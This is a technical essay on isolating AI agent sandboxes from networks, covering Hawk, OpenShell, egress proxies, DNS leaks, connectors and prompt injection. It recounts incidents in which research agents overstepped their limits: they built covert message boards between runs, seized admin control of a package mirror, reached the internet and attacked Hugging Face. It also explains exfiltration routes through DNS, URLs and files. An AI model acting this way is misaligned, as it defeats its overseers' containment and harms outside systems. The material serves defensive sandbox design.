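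The harness stays outside the sandbox and keeps the login credentials for the model. It sends commands and files in through Kubernetes's control interface, which the network rules don't affect. In the terms used earlier, the network is removed but the sandbox is not separated.

METR lists several side effects. A server inside the sandbox has to listen on the loopback address or on all addresses. The machine's own hostname resolves to an address the machine can't reach, so a program that contacts itself by hostname will fail even though nothing is wrong with it. Some databases and distributed computing tools do this, and an agent could spend a long time looking for the cause. The machine looks up the names of other services in the task only in a local file, and only the short form of each name works.

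The clock also goes uncorrected, because Amazon doesn't provide such a machine with NTP, the protocol that computers use to correct their clocks. An error of 20 parts per million, ordinary for a computer clock, comes to about 1.7 seconds a day. That is harmless in an evaluation of a few hours, but it could matter in a run of several weeks or when a task compares its timestamps with another machine's. METR adds that the virtual machine has up to one fewer virtual processor and 128 MiB less memory than one with a network card, presumably because the card needs software to serve it.

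Nitro imposes other restrictions that would apply even with a network card. Programs that build their own sandbox fail, including the Chromium browser unless the user turns its sandbox off. The kernel doesn't load extra modules on request, so protocols that exist only as modules are missing. METR gives the example of SCTP, which Landlock's TCP rules don't cover.

Hawk runs a strict sandbox on gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel in software, instead of Nitro if the task attaches a storage volume or contains a very large service, and it logs the reason. METR describes a missing network card for Nitro and for one network setting of Kata, another microVM system, but not for gVisor, so one task may have a network interface while another with the same strict setting doesn't. A builder who needs the card to be absent can specify Nitro, and Hawk then refuses a task with a volume instead of moving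 it to gVisor. Tasks that need a graphics processor can't use Nitro. Under METR's exception for them, the part that uses the processor runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

A Hawk sandbox without a network card can still be online. If the operator has enabled this setup, a strict sandbox that is allowed to reach named hosts has no card, and its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox.

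### Traces that survive removal

An agent on a machine without a network can still find traces of one in the machine's settings. The easiest to remove are settings meant for a connected machine, such as proxy addresses, the address of a package index, or the file that names the DNS server. Kubernetes also adds the address of its own control server to the settings of every container. Installer settings are worth checking first because the address of a private package index sometimes contains a password. Hawk gives its proxy settings only to the parts of a task that can use the proxy, so a service with network mode "none" doesn't get them.

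Building the sandbox leaves other traces. Builders usually prepare a container image, the set of files from which a container starts, on a connected machine. Installers leave caches, logs and records of where each package came from in the image. A builder can keep most of these traces out of the final image by installing everything in a temporary one and copying over only the finished programs.

Project files are harder to clean. A Git repository records the address it was copied from, which a builder can usually delete without affecting the task. But a lock file, which fixes the exact version of each package, often contains download addresses that the installer needs to recognise the packages. Deleting them may break the installation or change what the task measures.

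Error messages come from the kernel and the standard libraries, and rewriting them isn't practical, but the builder can make some of them less likely. If pip is set to use a local folder of packages and not the online index, a missing package produces a message that no matching version exists, with no failed name lookup. That message could mislead an agent into blaming the package's name or the Python version, as happened in the pip repair task. It would help to note in a comment in the settings file that the folder is the only source.

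The sandbox itself leaves traces. METR notes that gVisor reports its kernel version as "4.19.0-gvisor", which any agent that prints the version will see. The names of virtual hardware can also identify a cloud provider. A builder can't easily remove these traces, and has little reason to try if they have already told the agent in the prompt that the machine is offline. Cleaning is most useful for secrets and for settings that point to servers the agent can't reach, because those invite pointless attempts to connect.

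### Coding agents on Linux, macOS and Windows

Coding agents on a developer's own computer have to use what its operating system provides. Linux has all the software measures above. Early versions of Codex on Linux left the interfaces in place and used a seccomp filter to refuse internet sockets. Newer versions start commands through bubblewrap, a small program that creates namespaces, and can give them an empty network. Anthropic's Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux. When it allows some destinations, its commands can reach them only through a proxy outside the namespace, which they contact over a Unix socket that still works when the network is empty.

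Bubblewrap depends on a Linux feature that the surrounding system may not provide. METR lists Bubblewrap among the programs that fail inside Hawk's Nitro sandboxes, so a coding agent there can't build its usual sandbox. Whether it then stops or runs commands without one depends on the agent.

macOS has no network namespaces. Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, a part of the macOS kernel that checks a program's actions against a written profile. A profile can refuse all connections, but the Mac keeps its network card, and a program may be able to see it. Programs on a Mac also look up names through a shared system service, so a profile that allows that service lets lookups out even when it blocks everything else.

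On Windows, OpenAI had to combine several features. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* reports that the company rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs direct access to the developer's files and tools and because some editions of Windows lack it. Codex instead creates separate Windows accounts, including CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and runs commands under them with reduced rights, while firewall rules control network access. This is weaker than an empty namespace because the network interfaces remain and the protection depends on the rules. Windows controls those rules, so a command running under a sandbox account should not be able to change them without administrator rights.

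Docker's agent sandboxes avoid these differences by running each agent in a Linux microVM. The agent can use administrator rights inside the microVM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor as the boundary. By default the microVMs still have a network, with TCP traffic going through a proxy on the host and UDP disabled. For a developer on macOS or Windows who wants to remove the network rather than just block access to it, the simplest option is probably to run the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine with no network card.

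## Supplying packages and web pages without giving the agent a network

An agent in a virtual machine with no network card can't download packages or read web pages, and many tasks require one or both. The sandbox's builder can copy the material in beforehand, provide a frozen snapshot of a larger collection, run a package mirror, or let requests out through an egress proxy. With the later options, the builder has to predict less about what the task will need but relies more on a program with its own connection to the outside.

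### Four ways to bring material in

Copying works best when the builder knows what the task needs. She can run the installer while the machine is connected, or put a folder of packages on the disk and point pip at it. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a sandbox for one developer's laptop that supplies project code this way. The host shares the project with the sandbox as a read-only folder, the agent works on its own copy, and the developer fetches the finished work by hand at the end of the day. The agent finds only files, and it cannot get a library that nobody thought to include.

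A sandbox can also be online during setup and offline afterwards. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes about a product of his employer, the cloud company Vercel. He suggests installing packages from the public registry during a trusted setup phase, then removing access to the registry before any generated code runs. Vercel's firewall can change its policy without restarting the sandbox. Setup should finish before the agent's first command, or the agent will have seen the network work. The builder should also check that changing the policy closes open connections, since a rule that blocks new ones may not affect them.

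A snapshot is a frozen copy of, for example, a whole package index on a given date or a few million web pages. The builder no longer has to guess exactly which packages the agent will need, but she needs room to store the snapshot, and its contents go out of date. That can help in a test, because a snapshot from before a bug's fix came out can't contain the fix. If she provides the snapshot as a folder, the sandbox still has no network. If she serves it from a web server on the sandbox's private network, the agent sees something like a small internet with missing pages, and it can tell from a dead link or an old date that it is reading a copy.

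A package mirror usually fetches a package from the public registry the first time someone requests it, then keeps a copy. It can therefore supply almost any package, and installs keep working when the public registry is down. But the mirror is a complete server program with accounts, an administration interface and undiscovered flaws, and it is connected to the internet. The agent finds the mirror's address in pip's settings. If the agent receives a package released that morning, it can infer that the mirror has a live connection.

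An egress proxy with an allowlist can supply web pages as well as packages, but somebody has to maintain the list and read the logs, and some programs don't work through a proxy. Small mistakes in the list can be serious. Tuttle mentions empty allowlists that permitted everything, and host names that the policy checker and the proxy interpreted differently.

| Option | What it costs the builder | What the agent can find | Outside connection while the agent runs |
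|---|---|---|---|
| Files copied in beforehand | Working out everything the task needs | Files and installer settings | None |
| Read-only snapshot | Storage, and contents that age | A folder, or an internal server with gaps and old dates | None, if the server has none |
| Package mirror | A server to run, repair and watch | The server's address, and perhaps a login | The mirror's own |
| Egress proxy with an allowlist | A list to maintain, and programs that fail | Proxy settings, often a certificate authority, and refusals | The proxy's, to each permitted host |

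A sandbox can contain copied package files and a folder of saved web pages and still have no network. If it connects to a package mirror or a proxy, its network access is filtered rather than removed, even if its builder calls it offline.

### One request through Hawk's proxy

Hawk, the evaluation system described earlier, can run an egress proxy for each strict sandbox that needs access to specific hosts. The proxy runs outside the sandbox. For example, an evaluator could permit pypi.org, which lists Python packages, and files.pythonhosted.org, which stores them, so that the agent can install packages with pip.

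Pip reads the proxy's address from the sandbox's settings and sends its request there, giving the host by name. The proxy looks up the numeric address, so pip doesn't have to. The proxy permits the request only if the name exactly matches one on the evaluator's list. METR gives the example of hf.co, a Hugging Face address. Permitting it does not permit the two other hosts that a Hugging Face download needs, and if the evaluator forgets them, downloads will start and then fail.

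The proxy then checks the request's method. For hosts on the plain list, it accepts GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web's methods for reading, with at most one byte of attached data. It refuses POST, the usual method for sending a form or a file. For GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, it also accepts the POST requests that git uses to download a project, so an agent can clone a project but can't push changes to it. An evaluator can allow other requests by writing a rule that names the host, methods and paths.

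The proxy has to decrypt the request to read its method. As with Beam's filter, the sandbox trusts the proxy's own certificate authority, so pip accepts the proxy's certificate in place of PyPI's. The proxy looks up the host and refuses to connect if the name resolves to a private or reserved address, since a permitted public name could otherwise lead to a machine inside the evaluator's own network. If the address is allowed, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real host, passes the request on and logs it.

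Some downloads, such as a private model on Hugging Face, need a login. The evaluator stores the access token with the harness and names it in a rule. The proxy adds the token to each encrypted request that the rule allows, replacing any login in the same header, and strips cookies from the request and the reply. The agent doesn't receive the token, so it can't copy it to another site or leave it in a file. However, some web pages repeat back the headers they receive, which would show the token to the agent, so METR tells evaluators to limit the rule to the paths that need the token.

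The rule also does not control whose account the agent uses. An agent that has found a key elsewhere may be able to send it to a permitted host in another part of the request.

### Placeholder addresses and a scan that finds every port open

Programs that ignore proxy settings, such as ssh, can't reach any named host this way. Hawk uses a different route when evaluators give a Nitro sandbox without a network card access to the whole internet. This route carries every TCP connection from any program, so names have to resolve in the usual way.

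Hawk answers each name lookup with a stand-in address, never the host's real one, whether or not the host exists. The stand-ins come from a block of 32,768 addresses inside a range that internet standards reserve for testing network equipment. When a program connects to one, the proxy translates it back into the name and contacts the real host. Once 32,766 names are in use, the next name takes the address that has gone unused the longest, so METR recommends that programs look a name up again instead of storing its address.

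This design makes port scans unreliable. A scanner tries to connect to each port on a machine and counts the port as open if something accepts the connection. Here, the sandbox's side accepts the connection before the proxy has tried the real host, so every port looks open. The connection breaks afterwards if the host refuses or doesn't answer. A fast scan may also get false refusals, because the proxy keeps only 8,192 destinations at a time, each for about five seconds after its last new connection, and refuses new ones once it reaches that limit. A quick scan of all 65,535 possible ports on a machine could report thousands of open ports and then a run of refusals, neither of which would reveal anything about the machine. An agent on a security task can learn whether a service exists only by sending it a request and waiting for the reply.

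The two routes leave different traces. On the route for named hosts, an agent that prints its settings finds the proxy's address, the proxy's certificate authority and the names that bypass the proxy. Those names include the task's other services and a suffix that Kubernetes uses for internal names, so the agent can also work out what kind of system it is on. The settings don't list the permitted hosts, so unless the prompt does, the agent has to find them by trial, and each failed guess adds another refusal to its context.

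On the whole-internet route, Hawk sets no proxy variables and adds no certificate, so each site presents its own certificate. But made-up domain names resolve, all the IP addresses come from one reserved block, and a ping fails with "Operation not permitted".

Claude Mythos 5 took unfamiliar certificate authorities as one sign that it was in a simulation, so the prompt for a sandbox with a proxy should say that the permitted hosts are real systems.

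### How OpenShell intercepts a connection

A seccomp filter can't read the address of a connection, but it can make the Linux kernel pause the calling program and notify a second program, which examines the call and determines its result. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, uses this mechanism.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a small program, which NVIDIA calls the sandbox, that runs inside a boundary with the agent, and a supervisor that runs outside it and makes all the decisions. When a program that the agent started opens a TCP connection or looks up a name, the kernel pauses it. The sandbox identifies the program and passes the request to the supervisor over an encrypted channel. The supervisor checks the request against a policy, resolves the name and adds any login the policy provides. It then opens the real connection and relays the data.

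The supervisor has to open the connection itself, because if it only approved the address and let the original call continue, the program could change the address in its memory after the check.

Besides intercepting connections, OpenShell removes the ordinary network, so a program that escaped interception would have no other route out. In Docker and Podman, two container systems, it turns off networking in the agent's container. A virtual machine gets no network device. On Kubernetes, a network policy permits only the channel to the supervisor. This is weaker because it depends on the cluster's network software to enforce the policy, and NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* tells operators to verify that it does.

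OpenShell also blocks the agent from using io_uring and vsock sockets, two of the workarounds described in the previous section, although the sandbox program itself may use vsock to reach the supervisor. Programs can still list the network interfaces, but in a Docker sandbox, as in airlock, that list is a poor guide to whether downloads work.

The agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place. If the supervisor disconnects, the agent freezes, and OpenShell ends the run if the connection doesn't recover by a deadline.

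A policy can restrict which programs may contact a destination, for example by letting git but not a browser connect to GitHub. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program the first time it runs and refuses its connections if the file later changes. Per-program rules are less useful for interpreters, because all of an agent's Python scripts run as the same program. A rule that lets Python reach the package index presumably covers any script the agent writes.

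Two OpenShell defaults could surprise a builder. If a policy lists a host without naming a protocol to inspect, OpenShell allows requests to that host with any method or path. If the builder adds rules for requests, OpenShell at first logs violations but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode and reading the logs before turning on enforcement, which is sensible for a developer who doesn't want to break her own tools. With a dangerous workload, however, even carefully written read-only rules block nothing until someone turns on enforcement.

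When the agent asks for a host that isn't on the list, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator, who can approve it. Approval lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox, so permissions build up over a long run. NVIDIA also runs a formal check, a mathematical analysis of the policy, on rules the agent proposes. For example, a rule that would open a new host to requests carrying credentials needs a person's approval.

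NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox's own container or virtual machine and started the agent as a restricted process. An agent that escaped its process restrictions would then have been in the same container or virtual machine as the program enforcing the policy. In the present design, the supervisor runs outside, and an agent that escaped those restrictions would still be in a container with no network and none of the real credentials.

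Builders disagree on whether a proxy should decrypt traffic. Hawk decrypts requests to named hosts, and OpenShell decrypts by default too. Vercel's firewall usually reads only the host name, which a browser or installer sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection. It decrypts traffic only for destinations where the user has asked it to add a login or inspect requests. Winninger's proxy never decrypts. He accepts a shallower check so that the proxy never handles the contents, and he thinks OpenShell might be a much better sandbox than his own. A proxy that doesn't decrypt can't distinguish a download from an upload, so decrypting seems worth the trouble for an agent with access to secrets.

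### Why a name lookup is network access

Looking up a domain name uses the network, though a builder may see it as only preparation for that and leave it working in a sandbox that is otherwise offline. The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that answers lookups. If the resolver doesn't know the answer, it passes the question on until it reaches a server controlled by the domain's owner, who sees the name and chooses the reply. An agent that can look up any name can therefore send short pieces of text to a stranger and get text back without connecting to any website.

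A name lookup can carry only a little data, since a name can have at most 253 characters, but a password is shorter than that. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name lookups on 20 September 2026 and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

A lookup therefore needs the same policy as a connection. Vercel filters both with the same list of domains, and in OpenShell the supervisor resolves names. Hawk's stand-in addresses have a similar effect, because lookups get an answer without anyone contacting the domain's owner, and the proxy contacts the outside only when a program connects.

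Hawk's ordinary default is looser. METR states that a sandbox with no network configuration can still reach the cluster's name server and its sibling services, and that only the network mode "none" removes both. This leaves a way out if the name server forwards queries for outside names, so anyone building on a Kubernetes cluster should check whether it does. A sandbox meant to be offline needs no resolver, because a local file of names and addresses is enough for the services inside it.

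### Data sent to a permitted host

An allowlist restricts where an agent can send data, but not what it sends. METR acknowledges this about its own system, giving the example of an upload to a package index, and NVIDIA calls every permitted destination a potential path for leaking data. An agent can leak data without bad intentions. Tuttle describes an agent that reads a project in which someone has hidden an instruction, perhaps in a bug report, to send private files elsewhere. If the agent obeys, it can send anything it can read to any host on the list without breaking out of its virtual machine.

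Restricting the agent to GET requests stops it from attaching data, but it can still put data in the address. Suppose a host accepts 1,000 characters of the agent's choosing in each request, drawn from 64 possible characters. Each character carries 6 bits, so a request carries 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. A 40-character access key fits easily into one request, while a 10-gigabyte file would need more than 13 million. Limiting the number of requests is therefore a good way to protect something large, such as a model's weights, but almost useless for a password. It is better to keep a password out of the sandbox, as Hawk, OpenShell and Vercel do by adding logins outside it.

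For data to leak, someone must also be able to read what the agent sends. Text in the address of a request to a package index ends up in the index's logs, which few outsiders can see. On a site where anyone can publish, the agent could post the same text publicly. When choosing which hosts to permit, a builder should consider who can read what the agent sends there and who can write what it reads. Sites that host other people's projects are risky in both respects, and coding agents need them most often. Hawk's exception for git is a reasonable compromise, because the agent can read public projects but can't add to them.

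The same problem arises inside a company when sandboxes share a service. If one run can write to the service and another can read from it, the runs can communicate without contacting the internet.

### OpenAI's package mirror

An allowlist also doesn't limit where a permitted host can connect, so the agent may still have transitive access, which means reaching a network through another system that is connected to it. In Miller and colleagues' diagram, the allowlist covers only the lines that start at the sandbox, but what the agent might reach depends on whole paths. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that if the agent can take over a listed service, the sandbox can reach whatever that service can.

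OpenAI's research sandboxes had this weakness in the spring of 2026. Some were meant to run without internet access, and others needed packages or limited browsing. OpenAI ran an internal mirror on Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, so that the sandboxes would not contact public registries directly. Many sandboxes used the same login, which let agents leave files on the server as well as fetch packages, without exploiting a software flaw.

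The first known file an agent wrote there dates from 20 April. The note asking for a missing protein file followed on 12 May, and over the next few weeks such notes grew into a message board that separate runs used to trade requests and information. By 26 May agents had found a weakness in the mirror and were using its internet connection to reach outside sites, relying partly on what they had read on the board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access around that time.

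Two more warnings followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test, who were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the mirror unavailable. The next day responders took it offline after discovering that agents had obtained administrator control of it.

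OpenAI brought a rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July. It had removed the shared login from new sandboxes, blocked the functions the agents had abused and restricted the kinds of requests they could make. Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website again. Later that day they set up a new message board in a part of the mirror that wasn't meant for messages.

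The rebuild fixed the server's known flaws, but agents could still reach the server, and the server could still reach the internet. The agents then found other flaws. A server program this large will nearly always have more, so the repair depended on nobody finding the next one quickly.

On 9 July, an agent that had already broken out of its container tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then went through the mirror. The network filter made little difference because it permitted traffic to the mirror. The attack on Hugging Face followed from 11 to 13 July.

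GitLab's article, published in August before OpenAI's full technical report, says the escape happened within the first hour of a test. That may be accurate for a single run, but the technical report shows that agents had been writing to the mirror for 79 days by 8 July. The research model that did most of the damage had also trained while the message board and the route out existed. Its speed in July is therefore poor evidence of how fast an agent would break out of an unfamiliar sandbox, and better evidence that a leak during training can teach a model where to look.

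### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began containing the incident on 20 July. It cut off all outbound access from the research sandboxes at first, required each sandbox to run in a microVM, and blocked access to the mirror, which it later removed from the research container system. It also reported the flaws to JFrog and helped the company test the fixes, which anyone running the same product should install.

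The longer-term plan begins with a rule that sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted work may have neither direct nor transitive internet access, which OpenAI enforces with technical controls. To check such a rule, a builder has to list every service that a sandbox can contact, then every service that those can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. This is the same procedure as for a self-contained task, but it traces connections instead of files. The result can change over time, because somebody may give an internal server a new connection for reasons unrelated to agents.

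The second change is to have two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If each layer failed independently in 1 run out of 100, both would fail together in 1 run out of 10,000. But that calculation covers only traffic that both layers are supposed to block. If both permit the mirror, traffic through it passes them every time, so the second layer does not protect against the route that the agents used in July. It does protect against a mistake in a firewall rule or a break-out like the one on 9 July, which got an agent past its container but not past the outbound controls.

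The third change therefore addresses the July route most directly. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk sandboxes can still contact. GitLab suggests how to do this for a package server. The sandbox only needs to download packages, so the builder can block the server's administrative functions and any others that an installer never uses. The server should be able to connect only to the registries it serves. An agent that took over such a server could then reach only the public registries, not the whole internet. This is a large improvement, but registries accept uploads, so they remain a possible way to send data out.

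GitLab also recommends treating an internal service as if it faced the internet whenever untrusted code can reach it, and watching for unusual traffic. Unusual traffic is easier to spot on a mirror than on most servers because installers behave predictably. Long connections, bulk outbound transfers and repeated requests for packages that don't exist would all stand out, and probably would have in May.

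None of these precautions would have prevented the message board, which needed only a place that one run could write to and another could read. The builder could prevent this with a mirror that sandboxes cannot write to in any way, or with a separate instance for each run that is deleted afterwards. Separate instances are safer because a mirror also stores what agents ask it to fetch, and in some designs those requests leave traces that other runs can see. They cost more to run, although they could share one read-only package store.

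OpenAI still lets high-risk sandboxes use one service, which supplies cached web content for specific workflows. The service gives a sandbox transitive access to the internet if it fetches pages missing from its cache, but acts only as a snapshot if it returns an error instead. OpenAI reserves live fetching for other workloads and approves it case by case. It had reason to be strict, because on 26 May agents used an earlier version of the service to create repositories on Hugging Face.

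## Tools that act for the agent outside the sandbox

An agent can read a web page even if its sandbox has no network connection. The model writes a tool call for the page, the harness passes the request to a program on another machine, and the page comes back as text at the end of the prompt. The request never passes through the sandbox, so removing the sandbox's network interface has no effect on it.

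The harness runs shell commands inside the sandbox, but it can run other tools anywhere. A web search tool sends a query to a search engine and returns titles and excerpts. A hosted browser runs on another machine, opens the pages the agent asks for, and returns their text or screenshots. A connector carries out requests in another system, such as a company's calendar or customer database, using a login the agent never sees. If the agent messages another agent, the reply may include something that agent has just read online.

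An agent with any of these tools is in contact with a network, because it receives data from one. It also sends data, since the model chooses the search terms, the page address and the text of the message.

### Tools on the model provider's servers

Some companies that host models also run tools for them, such as web search. The search happens on the provider's servers while the model is working on its reply, so neither the sandbox nor the harness contacts the search engine. METR tells Hawk's users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access. Hawk's list of permitted hosts doesn't limit these tools, because the provider's servers can reach the whole internet.

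Hawk sends its model requests through a gateway, Middleman, which an operator can set to block provider-run tools in strict evaluations. Middleman then rejects requests that use the provider's search or page-fetching tools, or that give the provider's code-execution machines network access. It also rejects requests that refer to an image or file by web address, since the provider would have to fetch it. Images sent inside the request still work. The error message names the rejected item but not the setting that would allow it, because the model under test may read the message.

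This restriction has gaps that an evaluator could easily miss. All tasks in an evaluation set share a login token, and only the set's isolation level restricts that token. If someone marks a few tasks as strict in an otherwise standard set, those tasks get strict sandboxes but unrestricted provider tools, though Hawk prints a warning at launch. A set that runs on the user's own credentials has no restriction at any isolation level.

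Two tools that seem similar to a model can also follow different rules. Anthropic says that when a company connects Claude Desktop to an outside model provider, the provider runs Web Search by default, while Web Fetch is limited by the company's allowlist. An agent that can't fetch a page may therefore still get excerpts from it by searching. If the company chooses its own search service, the app stops offering the provider's.

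### The confused deputy

A connector uses its own login to carry out requests that someone else wrote. This creates an old computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run.

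Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let its users run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

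Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse names in its own directory either, since some users may have legitimate access to that directory. A list of sensitive files would need an update whenever someone added a file. Tymshare gave programs a way to specify which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

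His solution is the capability, which combines a name with a permission and which Miller and colleagues also defend. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

The same mistake is easy to make with a connector. Suppose a company's ticket connector logs in with an account that can open every customer's ticket, and the agent supplies the ticket number. If the agent is working for a customer who may see only one ticket, the connector will still open any other ticket whose number the agent supplies, because its account has permission and nothing in the request shows which ticket the customer may see. Hardy's approach would have the harness give the connector access to only the customer's ticket at the start of the run, so the agent would not supply a number.

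A model can also be a confused deputy, for example when it obeys an instruction that someone has hidden in a bug report. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a model has no internal boundary between its instructions and the material it works on. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks builders can reduce the risk but not remove it.

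Hardy's remedy suggests why. A programmer can specify which capability the compiler should use each time it writes a file. A model's tool call has no equivalent, because it doesn't record whether the idea came from the user or from a web page. A builder can still apply the remedy to the tools, which limits the damage but leaves the model just as easy to confuse. David C recommends fixed limits on what tools can do, enforced by ordinary programs. He suggests judging the risk by imagining that the attacker could use the tools directly.

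He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anyone can write a web page, so under this rule an agent would lose access to private tickets after its first web search. The rule is too strict for a lot of office work, but a harness could easily enforce it by refusing certain tools for the rest of the run.

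### Where the harness calls the model from

Hawk's harness, a program called the runner, stays outside the sandbox and sends each prompt to Middleman with a short-lived login token. The sandbox contains neither a key for the model nor Middleman's address, so an agent that searched every file in it would not find out how its replies arrive. METR makes Hawk reject any evaluation whose configuration includes a key.

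The runner has open access to the internet because it has to reach the gateway and install packages, including the code for the evaluation's tasks. Hawk runs on Inspect, a framework from AISI that has built-in tools, including a shell and web search, and lets task authors write their own. A custom tool's code runs in the runner unless it passes the work to the sandbox. If a custom tool downloads a page from the runner, the download will probably succeed however strict the sandbox is.

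The alternative is to run the harness inside the sandbox, for example by putting a complete coding agent such as Claude Code in a container. The container then needs a route to the model and usually a login. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that this puts the agent's code next to the credentials, and that the run is lost if the container dies. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it is promoting a service that runs the harness separately, but METR chose the same separation for its own tests.

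A builder who keeps the harness inside the sandbox can at least withhold the real key. AISI gave one sandbox dummy keys, dummy model addresses and a proxy, partly to hide its own identity from the agent. The agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to outside services, and identified AISI from their certificates. The proxy could hide AISI's identity only if the agent had no other way to reach the network.

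Wherever the harness runs, its connection to the model is also a way to send data out, because prompts contain whatever the agent has read. VirtusLab's *Network isolation*, a guide for engineering teams, suggests considering whether to keep sensitive files out of the agent's context. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, other programs there may also be able to send requests to the model provider. If the provider accepts requests for web searches, a program that can reach it can search the web even when the sandbox's allowlist contains only the provider. A gateway that rejects such requests, as Middleman can, prevents this.

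### Files as delayed messages

Files an agent writes can carry information out of a sandbox with no network, because someone usually collects the agent's work and uses it. When a developer copies the agent's code to her laptop and runs the tests, the code runs with her network connection and logins, perhaps hours after the sandbox has closed. If a company's build server tests every change automatically, the same thing happens without anyone deciding to run the code. It can also happen without the agent intending it. For example, a test that downloads sample data will fail in the sandbox and then work on the build server.

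The risky files are those that a program with network access will act on, such as build instructions, package lists, editor settings and the coding agent's own settings. VirtusLab describes a worm that spread in 2026 through more than 170 public packages by writing commands into Claude Code's settings. VirtusLab now recommends recording every change the agent makes outside its working files, because a log of blocked connections won't show a file that takes effect later.

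Replies can come back the same way. If the next run starts from the same folder, the agent may find test results or error messages from a connected machine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two commercial agent products. User approval was not a reliable boundary in one, and storage persisted between sessions in the other. A builder should therefore start each run with fresh storage and not rely on user approval alone.

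Review still helps if the reviewer reads the raw file rather than a formatted version and concentrates on what changed. METR also recommends that a person approve tool calls as they happen in high-risk runs, because network isolation limits which systems an agent can reach but not what it does on them.

Narrow formats make review easier and sometimes unnecessary. If a run's only output is a pass or fail mark for each of 50 tests, it can carry at most 50 bits. A 40-character access key can contain 240 bits, which would take at least five runs to send. A list of marks can't contain a command. The program that reads the list should reject anything else, because trying to repair a malformed file gives the agent more influence over the result. Narrow formats work for test scores but not for code, which has to be able to express almost anything.

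The most useful rule for the agent's code is that no machine with network access runs it automatically. The build server can wait for a review, or it can run the agent's changes in a sandbox with the same network restrictions as the agent's own. The sandbox is better for a team that produces many changes, because reviewers get tired.

### An inventory of one agent's tools

A builder can find out what an agent can reach by listing every tool and noting where it runs, what it can reach, what the agent controls in the request and what comes back. The list should come from the harness's configuration, because the tool descriptions in the prompt don't show which machine runs each tool. It should also include anything else that carries data in or out, such as the model call, the project files and any person with access to the sandbox.

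Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs that customers report. The agent has a shell in a microVM without a network card, a search tool that the model provider runs, and a connector to the company's ticket system.

| Route | Where it runs | What it can reach | What the agent controls | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | The microVM | Files in the microVM | The whole command | Output and error messages |
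| Web search | The model provider's servers | The public web | The search terms | Excerpts that anyone could have written |
| Ticket system | A company server | Every ticket, and customers by email | The ticket number and the text of replies | Text written by customers and staff |
| Model call | The harness, outside the microVM | The model provider | Much of the prompt's text | The model's next reply |
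| Project files | The company's build server, after the run | Package registries and test machines | The contents of the files | Perhaps test results in a later run |

The company has removed the network from the shell, but the agent as a whole is in the filtered arrangement. It can get text from the web and send text to customers, within the limits of the search tool and the connector. The statement "our agent runs without a network" would be true only of the microVM.

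The table also helps a builder spot risky combinations. Strangers can write some of what the search tool and the ticket system return, and the agent can send text out through both, which gives four combinations of input and output. In one, a web page could lead the agent to send customers a false reply. In two others, a customer's ticket or a web page could lead it to put private data into a search, which would send that data to the search company.

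The worst combination involves only the ticket system. One customer writes a ticket that leads the agent to open another customer's ticket and copy it into the reply. This is the same problem as Hardy's billing file, and it would remain possible with web search turned off. Limiting the connector to one ticket per run prevents it.

The company could extend the removed arrangement to the whole agent by replacing the search with a saved copy of the documentation and putting the customer's ticket in the project folder. The agent would write its reply to a file, and an employee would check and send it. The agent would still not be separated, because the harness calls a model over the internet and the build server is connected.

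### What a program between the agent and its tools must guarantee

Checking an agent's tool calls protects a system only if the agent has no other way to affect it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states this condition precisely. It proposes a program called the Airlock (not the virtual machine tool of the same name), which runs a tool call only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the call follows an agreed set of rules.

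In one example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. An email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but it can't prove that the address is approved, so nothing is sent. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. The agent also never holds the passport's contents, so it can't send them another way.

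The condition is that the agent acts on the system only through the calls that the Airlock selects from its requests. Here "the agent" means the model, the harness and every process they start. Ciliberto and colleagues break the condition into three requirements:

1. Nothing else the agent does, through any channel, changes the outside world, the Airlock's record of it, or the internal state of a running tool. Files, network connections, shared memory and messages to other processes all count as channels.
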